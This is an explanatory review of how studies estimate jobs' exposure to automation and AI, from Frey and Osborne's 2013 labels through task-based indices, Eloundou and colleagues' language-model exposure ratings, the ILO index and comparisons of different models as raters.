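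Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of yes-or-no labels by training models on the same expert answers in two forms. In the first, they labeled an occupation 1 or 0 if at least 75 percent of the experts agreed and left it out otherwise. A logistic model trained on these labels produced the familiar two peaks and put 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk. In the second, each occupation kept the average of the experts' answers, such as 0.63 for accountants. A model trained on these averages, called a fractional model because it predicts a share, produced a single hump in the middle and put 12 percent at high risk. Both models ranked the broad occupational groups in the same order.

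Both versions used the 0.7 cutoff, but it means different things in each. In the yes-or-no version, a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent probability that an occupation belongs with those the experts agreed were at risk. In the fractional version, it means that about 70 percent of experts would say yes, and only 18 of the roughly 100 occupations in the survey reached that level. Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower figure more plausible, partly because the fractional model predicted held-out cases better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with slightly over 0.6. The two models predicted different things, though, so the comparison is weak.

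### Dexterity pointed the wrong way

Frey and Osborne theorized that jobs requiring skilled hands or work in awkward spaces should be harder to automate, but in their results these jobs are easier to automate.

Coelli and Borland compared each of the nine O*NET variables with the labels and then with the model's predictions. Among the 70 labeled occupations, none of the three perception and manipulation variables had a clear relationship with the label. Across 698 occupations, all three rose with the predicted probability of automation. An occupation with a probability of 1 has a manual dexterity level about 1.1 points higher than one with a probability of 0, a large gap given that the average among the labeled occupations is 1.8. The creative and social variables fell as the probability rose, which is consistent with the theory.

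Coelli and Borland's explanation is that jobs requiring dexterity tend to require less creative and social skill. The labels fit this explanation. Sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and electronics assemblers got a 1, while surgeons, dentists and hairdressers got a 0. All of them work with their hands, and the two groups differ mostly in whether they deal with patients and clients, so the labels give little basis for a model to treat dexterity as protection against automation.

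Coelli and Borland fitted an ordinary logit model to the same 70 labels to see whether the unusual classifier was responsible. With all nine variables included, manual dexterity and cramped work space had the expected negative sign. Finger dexterity had a positive sign, as did negotiation, which was supposed to be a social bottleneck. The individual signs are unreliable because the variables overlap and there are only 70 cases.

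Coelli and Borland then used the logit, and an extended version that allowed for curves and interactions, to predict automation for all 698 occupations. The link between manual dexterity and predicted automation shrank to 0.41 points with the logit and 0.36 with the extended version, but it stayed positive. They concluded that the problem lay mainly in the hand-labeling. The drop suggests that Frey and Osborne's classifier also strengthened the pattern.

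Perkio found something similar in *The Future of Work*, a student project at Oxford supervised by Osborne. Perkio searched 67 O*NET variables for the combination that best reproduced the 70 labels. The best combination had only two variables, originality and service orientation, neither of which measures manual skill.

Frey and Osborne saw that the three variables were high in the medium-risk group, and took this to mean that those jobs could not be automated until robots improved. But manual and finger dexterity are slightly higher still in the high-risk group, the jobs they expected to be automated first. Coelli and Borland also argue that if a bottleneck really blocks automation, one should be enough to prevent it, however easy the rest of the job is to automate. They could not tell whether the model was flexible enough to learn such a rule from the labels.

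Manual jobs supplied much of the 47 percent. In Coelli and Borland's breakdown, 60.7 percent of employment in routine manual occupations and 48.8 percent in non-routine manual occupations counted as high risk. If dexterity had protected jobs as Frey and Osborne described, some of these workers would presumably have fallen below the cutoff.

### Moving the cutoff

Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk for a range of cutoffs, using Frey and Osborne's scores and two logit models of their own.

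| Cutoff | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logit | Extended logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.60 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.80 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

The figure at 0.70 is 48.2 percent rather than 47 because their employment data leave out the self-employed.

Frey and Osborne's total depends on their cutoff of 0.7, and no fact about technology makes that the right cutoff. Lowering it to 0.6 adds 11.5 percent of all employment to the total, and raising it to 0.9 removes 17 percent.

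The extended logit barely responds to the cutoff, but that probably doesn't make it more reliable. It has many terms fitted to only 70 labels, and such models often give extreme probabilities whether or not the data justify them. The choice of model also matters at the original cutoff, where the two logits give 54 and 55 percent from the same labels.

### How the same scores gave 9 percent

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. They used the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey of adults in OECD countries that asks workers what they do in their jobs.

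They first had to attach Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in the survey. The survey data grouped occupations much more coarsely than Frey and Osborne had, so each worker matched several scores. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn gave each worker all of them, with equal weights at first. They then fitted a model that predicted the score from the worker's tasks and characteristics, increased the weight of the scores closest to the prediction, and repeated the two steps until the weights stopped changing. If $y_{ij}$ is one of the possible scores for worker $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score, the weight is

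$$w_{ij} = \frac{f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ij})}{\sum_{j} f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ij})},$$

where $f$ is the standard normal density, which is highest when the two scores are equal. The final model gave every worker an individual probability. In the United States, 9 percent of workers had a probability of 70 percent or more.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attribute the drop from 47 percent to differences between workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne's model gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of them can do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. It gave retail salespersons 92 percent, but only 4 percent of them work with neither.

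The second example supports a different complaint. If 96 percent of salespeople deal with other people, they are much alike in this respect, and the problem is that the score for the whole occupation was too high.

Coelli and Borland doubt that differences within occupations explain much of the gap. The survey data had only 39 occupation groups, so one group could contain both high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. A model that can't separate them will assign their workers intermediate scores.

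For example, suppose a worker's group contains two occupations, with scores of 0.20 and 0.95, and the model predicts 0.80. If the scores enter the formula as fractions, the weights come out at about 46 and 54 percent, barely changed from their starting values. The weighted average is 0.61, which puts the worker below the cutoff, although one occupation scores far above it and neither scores near 0.61.

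Osborne and Frey objected that the model used sex, education, age and income as well as tasks. It would therefore predict that a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is at less risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. This is a fair criticism of a model meant to measure tasks. They also argued that the work of taxi drivers or cashiers hardly varies between workplaces, and that where the work did vary, firms would simplify tasks to suit the machines. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. Because this argument is about the long run, it is hard to test against a survey of what workers do now.

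### The OECD's 14 percent

Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), an OECD working paper, addressed the coarse groups by reusing the 2013 hand labels with finer occupation codes. It also used survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. According to Lorenz and colleagues, the finer codes came from the Canadian part of the survey, and the OECD researchers applied the relationship they found there to other countries.

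An OECD study using finer occupation codes put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, and about 10 percent in the United States. The finer codes did not bring the figure back up to 47 percent, which suggests that coarse groups are not the whole explanation. Osborne and Frey pointed out that the OECD had used a linear model, which was less accurate than theirs at predicting hidden labels. They also noted that the median job in the OECD study had a 48 percent probability of automation.

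The cutoff matters even more in the OECD study than in the original. A further 32 percent of jobs had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent, so a cutoff of 50 percent would have raised the OECD's headline figure to 46 percent.

Frey later told the New Statesman that the 2013 study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". He complained that the OECD had not published a plot showing that differences within occupations accounted for the gap.

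For Austria, Lorenz and colleagues separated the two explanations. Their fractional model put 12 percent of workers at high risk when it used each worker's own tasks. When they gave everyone in an occupation the median tasks for that occupation, the figure rose to 20 percent. Differences within occupations therefore accounted for 8 percentage points. The switch from yes-or-no labels to averaged opinions accounted for most of the remaining gap, from 20 to 45 percent.

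The OECD study doesn't fully fit this account, because it also trained on yes-or-no labels and still got a low figure. A likely reason is that its survey questions predicted the labels less well than Frey and Osborne's nine variables did. A logistic model with weak predictors gives most jobs a probability near the middle, which is below the 0.7 cutoff.

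## What changed when people rated tasks and abilities instead of occupations?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published three indices that did not require anyone to judge whether machines could take over a whole occupation. Crowd workers rated individual work activities for one index and linked AI applications to human abilities for another. For the third, researchers used no raters and compared the wording of patents with that of job tasks. These designs avoided the 2013 problem of using a single label for accountants to cover 17 different tasks, but each introduced its own assumption.

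### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, found it daunting to imagine every way someone might automate a task. They thought it easier to identify what machine learning (software that improves at a task through experience) could do at the time, so they listed the conditions it needs and had people check work against them.

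Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower rated O*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities. For each activity, they marked 23 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the statements covered whether a machine can read the material, whether data exist, how routine or abstract the work is, and how much depends on the result. Ten people scored each activity, according to the researchers' slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. That makes about 476,000 answers.

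The suitability score of activity $d$ is an average of median ratings:

$$\text{SML}_d = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{q=1}^{23} r_{dq},$$

where $r_{dq}$ is the median rating of the activity on statement $q$. Tasks take their scores from the activities they belong to, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with important tasks counting for more.

The crowd workers only had to describe the work, not decide what machines could do as the 2013 labelers had, because the researchers had already built their view of machines into the rubric. For example, they scored low-stakes activities higher than high-stakes ones, an assumption absent from newer indices. The researchers also treated heavy physical activity as an obstacle. They limited the rubric to near-term uses and wrote that it would need updating as the technology changed.

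Weighting the statements equally is a further assumption. An activity rated 4 on 22 statements and 1 on the last scores 3.87, higher than at least three quarters of all activities, even if the last statement describes something that rules out machine learning altogether. In a companion paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues evaluated yes-or-no combinations of the ratings.

The crowd workers also scored each shared activity without reference to a particular job. They had no reason to think of grieving customers, which may be why funeral directors got the third-highest score, 3.89.

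Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many tasks in each occupation scored above the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile of all tasks. From this they concluded that most occupations have at least some tasks suitable for machine learning and that few, if any, have only suitable ones. They therefore expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. But the cutoffs are relative, so a quarter of tasks would pass the 75th percentile even if machine learning could do none of them. The count can show that high-scoring tasks are spread across many occupations, but not how many tasks machine learning can do.

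Task scores vary widely within occupations. The standard deviation is 0.31 across individual tasks but only 0.11 across occupation averages, and half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50. With about 20 tasks per occupation, assigning task scores to occupations at random would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.07, so much of the small difference between occupations could be chance. The paper also reports a within-occupation standard deviation of 0.596, which can't describe the same scores because the standard deviation across all tasks is only 0.31. A figure near 0.29 would fit, and would still show a large spread within occupations.

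### Linking AI applications to abilities

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from ten AI applications whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had tracked, including abstract strategy games, image recognition, translation, language modeling and the recognition of instrumental music. Their raters scored neither jobs nor tasks.

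About 2,000 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 200 for each application, then judged how the application related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes the judgment as whether the application could be used for the ability. The answers gave a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each application $i$ and ability $j$. An ability's exposure is the sum over the ten applications, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities:

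$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} I_{jk}}.$$

Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that occupation $k$ requires and $I_{jk}$ is its importance, each divided by the maximum of its scale.

Suppose there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 5 and static strength with an exposure of 1. (These exposures are invented.) For chief executives, O*NET gives oral comprehension an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, so its weight is $0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63$. Strength has a level of 0 and therefore no weight, and the chief executive scores 5. An invented furniture mover has a weight of 0.3 on comprehension and 0.4 on strength, and scores

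$$\frac{5 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.4}{0.3 + 0.4} \approx 2.7.$$

Felten and colleagues' rankings changed a great deal when they divided each occupation's exposure by the total abilities it requires, even though the ratings stayed the same. Before the division, surgeons were the third most exposed occupation and physicists the fourth. Afterward, physicists were 61st of 774 occupations and surgeons 387th. Surgeons fell further because they need a wide range of abilities, including steady hands, so their exposed abilities make up a smaller part of the total.

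Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the index can rank occupations but doesn't estimate what share of jobs is at risk. They intended the index to be neutral on whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

The new assumption is that an AI application related to a human ability can do work that requires that ability. Playing chess is plausibly related to deductive reasoning, but a chess program can't use that skill to settle an insurance claim. Adding up the applications' scores makes the problem worse, because ten applications that are each half-related to an ability give it the same exposure as five that are fully related and five that are unrelated.

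Felten and colleagues checked whether better-informed raters would have answered differently. The links between applications and abilities stayed consistent when the analysis included only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering. This is reassuring about using gig workers, but it doesn't test whether the survey asked them the right question.

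### Does the choice of applications matter?

Felten and colleagues gave the ten applications equal weight, so recognizing a musical track counted as much as reading comprehension. They reported that other sets of applications gave similar results. After ChatGPT came out, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, counted only language modeling. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones.

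Although the two sets of scores were nearly identical overall, only four of the original top 20 occupations remained in the top 20: judges, history teachers in higher education, psychologists, and arbitrators. Telemarketers were now first, and 14 of the 20 were college-level teachers of various subjects.

Rai (2026) suggests in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the correlation is high because the applications contribute little separate information. A single factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation across them. The finished index has a correlation of 0.85 with a measure of the cognitive ability that occupations require and −0.91 with a measure of manual ability. Rai concludes that the index mostly relabels cognitive work.

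That may be too harsh, because software that handles text and images should affect cognitive work most, and an accurate index would show this too. But the ratings still add little to knowing how much of a job is cognitive and how much is physical.

### Patents instead of raters

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured how much the text of patents overlaps with the text of job tasks, rather than using ratings. Webb counted a patent as AI if it concerned supervised learning, which trains a model on labeled examples, or reinforcement learning, which trains it on its successes and failures. A program then extracted verb-object pairs from the patent titles. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports about 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents.

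Webb extracted pairs from some 18,000 O*NET task descriptions in the same way and grouped similar nouns so that related objects would match. If many AI patents mention diagnosing a disease, for example, a task that involves diagnosing patients' illnesses gets a high score. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by how frequent, important and relevant the tasks are.

Webb could also test the method on past technologies, which was impossible for ratings made in 2018 or 2021. When applied to patents for software and industrial robots, the method identified occupations whose employment and wages later fell. This is better evidence than agreement among raters, but it only concerns robots and conventional software.

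Brookings praised the method for describing AI in "precise, objective terms". It is objective in that nobody scored any jobs, but judgment entered through the definition of an AI patent, the rules for matching words, and the assumption that patents reflect what machines can do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* points out that developers are likely to patent inventions tied to hardware, so the index gives less weight to tasks that general-purpose chatbots can do.

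Rai found a correlation of only 0.03 between Webb's scores and the 2021 index of Felten and colleagues, so two measures of "exposure to AI" can be practically unrelated. Webb's index was also only weakly related to cognitive ability (0.13). Rai counts this in its favor but notes that nobody has tested whether it measures AI exposure either.

### Goldman Sachs and a list of activities

The yes-or-no label returned in March 2023, this time for activities. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, were economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. Matuschak, in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, explains that they took each job's work activities from O*NET and compared them with a list of activities they believed AI would automate. They weighted the activities by importance and complexity, according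 to American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market*. In symbols, the exposed share of occupation $k$ is roughly

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{a \in S} w_{ak}}{\sum_{a} w_{ak}},$$

where $S$ is the analysts' list and $w_{ak}$ is the weight of activity $a$ in the occupation.

Their headline numbers measure different things:

- About two-thirds of current jobs in the United States and Europe were exposed to some degree of automation.
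- AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work.
- Worldwide, the exposed work was equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs.
- About 7 percent of US jobs could be replaced.

The first two figures are consistent. If a quarter of all work is exposed and all of it lies in two-thirds of jobs, those jobs are about 38 percent exposed on average. The 300 million figure is a sum of fractions of jobs, not a forecast that 300 million people will be out of work. The 7 percent of jobs is separate from the report's estimate that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent. American Action Forum describes the data as covering 900 occupational tasks, but it must mean 900 occupations.

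All of these figures except the GDP estimate follow fairly directly from the list $S$. As a rough sensitivity check, if O*NET's 41 standard work activities had equal weight in every job, each activity on the list would add 2.4 percentage points to the exposed share. Ten activities would give 24 percent, close to the published quarter, while seven would give 17 percent and thirteen would give 32 percent. If the global figure moved in proportion, it would run from about 210 million to 390 million jobs. Real weights differ between occupations, so a single important activity could add more than 2.4 points.

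A mistake on such a list also affects more occupations than a mistaken label did in 2013. Wrongly calling "getting information" automatable, for example, affects nearly every office job.

### Which occupations came out on top

The two indices that used crowd workers, and the language-modeling version of 2023, have no occupation in common among their top five.

| Rank | Suitability for machine learning, 2018 | AI occupational exposure, 2021 | Language modeling only, 2023 |
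|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concierges | Genetic counselors | Telemarketers |
| 2 | Mechanical drafters | Financial examiners | English literature teachers, college |
| 3 | Funeral directors and morticians | Actuaries | Foreign language teachers, college |
| 4 | Credit authorizers | Purchasing agents | History teachers, college |
| 5 | Brokerage clerks | Budget analysts | Law teachers, college |

The 2018 and 2021 indices agree more about the least exposed occupations. Plasterers are among the five lowest in the 2018 index and the 20 lowest in the 2021 index, which also include roofers, bricklayers and dancers. This reverses much of the 2013 ranking, in which manual jobs made up a large part of the 47 percent. Felten and colleagues ranked judges sixth most exposed, although the Oxford labelers had given them a 0. Accountants, labeled 1 in 2013, ranked eighth.

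Part of the reversal comes from the technologies each index covered. Frey and Osborne included robots, while Felten and colleagues set out to isolate AI software. Rating smaller units does not in itself move well-paid jobs to the top, since the 2018 index had a correlation of −0.14 with an occupation's wage percentile.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 and asked those with jobs whether they used generative AI at work. The answers provide a partial check on six exposure scores, including the three from 2018 to 2021 and the later language-model scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, and the 2018 index was among the weakest.

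A low figure doesn't prove that the raters misjudged the technology. Clerical and administrative workers, for example, used AI less than their jobs' exposure scores would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technology skills, or privacy and compliance rules, may explain the gap.

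## How were jobs rated for exposure to language models?

The most widely used index since 2023 comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Like the 2018 index, it rates small pieces of work, but it replaces the earlier index's 23 statements with one question about time. The question is whether access to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a worker needs to finish a task at the same quality. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, had co-written the 2018 index.

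The question concerned a worker using the model, not a model working alone. "The same quality" meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary but chose it because it was easy for annotators to interpret. They set it high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the estimates.

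### Four labels

The raw material was O\*NET's 19,265 tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities, for 1,016 occupations. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters then chose one of four labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model would not halve the time, or it would lower the quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
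- **E1, direct exposure.** A chat window alone would halve the time. Examples are writing, editing, translating, coding and summarizing medium-length documents.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone might not be enough, but "it is easy to imagine" software built on it that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's records.
- **E3, exposure through image tools.** The worker would also need a system that can read, caption or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses.

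E2 ratings depend heavily on the rater's imagination, and the examples in the rubric were generous. Negotiating contracts was rated E2 because each side could write down its position and have the model resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to accept such a tool. Frey and Osborne had counted negotiation among the bottlenecks to automation. Computer scientists who apply "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology were rated E1, a bold judgment about a chatbot of early 2023, because the model could have learned the theory in training.

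### Three scores from the same labels

Let $s_1$ be the share of an occupation's tasks labeled E1, and $s_2$ the share labeled E2 or E3. The three scores are

$$\alpha = s_1, \qquad \beta = s_1 + 0.5\,s_2, \qquad \zeta = s_1 + s_2.$$

Eloundou and colleagues treated alpha as a lower bound, zeta as an upper bound, and beta as their main measure. The 0.5 weight in beta is a convention, not an estimate, and represents the extra investment that added software requires.

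An invented museum education officer with ten tasks shows the difference.

| Task | Label | O\*NET status |
|---|---|---|
| Write letters to schools | E1 | Supplemental |
| Translate leaflets | E1 | Supplemental |
| Edit the newsletter | E1 | Supplemental |
| Summarize a 40-page visitor survey | E2 | Core |
| Answer inquiries from the museum's records | E2 | Core |
| Compile a weekly list of local events | E2 | Core |
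| Edit photographs for posters | E3 | Core |
| Lead school tours | E0 | Core |
| Set up craft tables | E0 | Core |
| Clean the handling collection | E0 | Supplemental |

With equal weights, alpha is 0.30, beta is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and zeta is 0.70. Beta is 0.50 even though seven of the ten tasks are exposed, four of them only with extra tools. An occupation with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks would also have a beta of 0.50, and so would one with ten E2 tasks, none of which a chatbot alone could speed up enough to count as E1.

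Eloundou and colleagues weighted all tasks equally for some results, and for others they gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. With the double weighting, the officer's weights add up to 16, and beta falls to (3 + 0.5 × 8)/16 = 0.44. The choice made little difference across all occupations. Using O\*NET's importance scores didn't change the findings much either, although leaving them out gave some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

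### Who did the rating

The index has two sets of ratings, one by people and one by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People mostly rated the detailed work activities. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity, and contracted annotators labeled the rest, along with some individual tasks. The annotators knew the models well from reviewing the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI. They did not come from a wide range of occupations, and the authors acknowledged that this could bias the annotators' judgments about unfamiliar work.

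The annotators also usually didn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers gambling cage workers, who cash checks for patrons in person, and online merchants, who email a confirmation. Crowd workers had faced the same problem in 2018. Eloundou and colleagues later collected extra labels for tasks with significant disagreement.

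GPT-4 rated every task, and it did see the occupation. The researchers adjusted its prompt to improve agreement with a sample of their own labels. This is a reasonable way to get a model to follow a rubric, but it makes agreement between GPT-4 and people weaker as independent evidence. If the researchers' labels had overstated what language models could do, the adjusted prompt would have carried some of that bias into GPT-4's ratings. They considered neither set of ratings the ground truth and presented the human ratings as their primary results.

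### Agreement of 80.8 percent, correlation of 0.223

Eloundou and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings task by task. They reported how often the labels matched, along with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The chance column below is calculated from how often each side used each label.

| Score | Labels compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Correlation |
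|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 or not | 80.8% | 75% | 0.223 |
| Beta | E0, E1 or E2 | 65.6% | 39% | 0.591 |
| Zeta | E0 or not | 82.1% | 50% | 0.654 |

Agreement on alpha is high almost entirely because E1 is rare. Out of every 1,000 tasks, people gave about 150 an E1 and GPT-4 gave about 140. With those totals, they could agree on 80.8 percent of tasks only if both chose E1 for about 49 and neither did for about 759. So GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had marked E1. A rater who never used E1 would have matched the human labels 85 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

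For beta, the raters had three labels, so they agreed less often, but the correlation is higher because a dispute between E1 and E2 counts as only half a point. People and GPT-4 disagreed on 34.4 percent of tasks. About half of these disagreements were over whether the task was exposed at all. In the rest, both considered the task exposed but disagreed about whether it needed extra software. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent about where language models might be useful, but inconsistent about what a chatbot could do by itself in 2023. Only the latter could have been tested at the time.

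A slightly different prompt also changed GPT-4's labels on 24 percent of tasks and lowered the average occupation's beta from 0.33 to 0.26.

Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks, probably because errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. Even so, their five occupations with the highest beta scores did not overlap. People ranked survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists highest, while GPT-4 ranked mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks highest.

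### The 80 percent and the 19 percent

The best-known result is that around 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed to language models, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta, which counts an E2 task as half a task.

The 19 percent figure is sensitive to that choice. With the human labels, 3 percent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under alpha, and 49 percent do under zeta. In the 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, the corresponding shares of jobs are 1.8 percent for language models with simple interfaces and just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included. Most of the exposure in the index therefore comes from tools that raters thought someone could build.

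Exposure generally rose with pay and with the preparation a job requires. In the human ratings, average beta was 0.06 for jobs needing little or no preparation and 0.47 for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, had no exposed tasks under any measure. The Oxford labelers had given dishwashers a 1 in 2013, but their question included robots.

Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about when firms would develop or adopt the software. They also doubted that a list of tasks fully describes a job, since it may leave out workers' unwritten skills. They wrote that if the list does not accurately represent how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

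They also described which tasks people and GPT-4 often found hard to rate. Some, such as meetings, would require several people to change their habits. Others, such as counseling, have rules or norms that call for human judgment, and some, such as making reservations, already had good software. In all these cases, the difficulty was less in judging what the model could do than in judging whether anyone would use it, which the rubric left to the raters.

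### How the scores became a standard input

Other researchers soon used the scores as data. Lund and colleagues chart a sample of later studies by universities, research organizations, AI companies and governments, and argue that these studies did not always repeat the limits stated in 2023. A Danish study of chatbot adoption could include only occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), an employment study, used the scores as its main measure of exposure.

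Studies that cite Eloundou and colleagues may not use the same ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses only the GPT-4 ratings. Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, uses the human ratings to study caste and jobs in India. *Who Counts as Exposed?* treats GPT-4's ratings as the benchmark, even though Eloundou and colleagues gave priority to the human ones. The choice affects the results, since GPT-4 rated 56 percent of tasks as exposed under the zeta measure and people rated 47 percent as exposed.

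The definition of exposure has also changed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 as judging whether it could do each task itself, at least as well as a person and in half the time. That is a stronger claim than the rubric's, which only requires that a worker using the model be twice as fast.

The 2023 labels also affect a measure of actual use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, records which O\*NET tasks people use Claude for. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a task can have a positive score in Anthropic's measure only if its 2023 beta was at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 labeled E0 therefore scores zero even if workers now use Claude for it. This means the measure can't be used to find tasks that the 2023 ratings wrongly ruled out, which could be one of the main uses of such a measure.

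The labels also reflect what a chatbot could do in 2023. Summarizing long documents and looking up current facts were examples of E2 then because the chatbot could not do them alone. The 2026 rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* assumes a system that browses the web and works in ordinary office software, so many such tasks could now count as E1. Updating the assumed technology doesn't settle the ratings, though, because newer models also give different ratings from one another when they apply the old rubric.

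Some researchers have reused the method instead of the scores. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses an index in which language models applied a similar time-saving test to tasks from an OECD survey of adult skills. The paper gives each broad occupation the same score in all 35 European countries it studies, which assumes that the work is much the same in each.

### The ILO's refined index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, began with a similar method. For its 2023 index, it had GPT-4 rate tasks from the international classification of occupations and justify each rating. That classification has no task weights, so every task counted equally within its occupation.

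In 2025, Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published a refined index based on nearly 30,000 tasks. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), they combined AI predictions with workers' survey answers and expert review. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* reports that a quarter of jobs worldwide are potentially exposed, and that these jobs are more likely to change than to disappear.

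Eloundou and colleagues had written that good labels would need people who do the work or know it in depth. The ILO's index partly meets this need but is open to a different error. Workers know their tasks but may misjudge what AI can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity, as the ILO pointed out in its 2026 brief. Expert review can correct some of these mistakes if the experts don't share them.

Mishra compared how three indices rank 130 occupation groups. The ILO index had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with both the Eloundou scores and the 2021 index of Felten and colleagues, which correlated at 0.92 with each other. This agreement is reassuring about the order of occupations, but part of it comes from all three indices putting farm and elementary jobs near zero.

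The remaining differences between the indices affect which graduates appear most exposed. Among salaried graduates in India, a one-standard-deviation higher Eloundou score went with about 20 percent higher monthly earnings, while the ILO score had no clear linear relationship with pay. The ILO index gives its highest scores to clerical jobs, and many graduates in those jobs earn modest pay, so earnings rise with exposure over most of the index's range and then fall.

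## How much do the scores change when the rater changes?

When a new rater applies the same rubric, the ranking of occupations by exposure usually changes little, but the share of jobs that count as highly exposed can become many times larger or smaller. Language models now do much of the rating, so researchers can measure both effects by having several models rate the same tasks.

### One rubric, four models

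Yin and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 rate O\*NET's tasks using the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, then compared the results with GPT-4's original ratings. Mean exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University, one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51 percent that way.

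Some of the gaps come from different readings of the question. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Claude rated supervising people as something AI tools could do, so chief executives and factory supervisors scored high. Gemini rated the same jobs very low.

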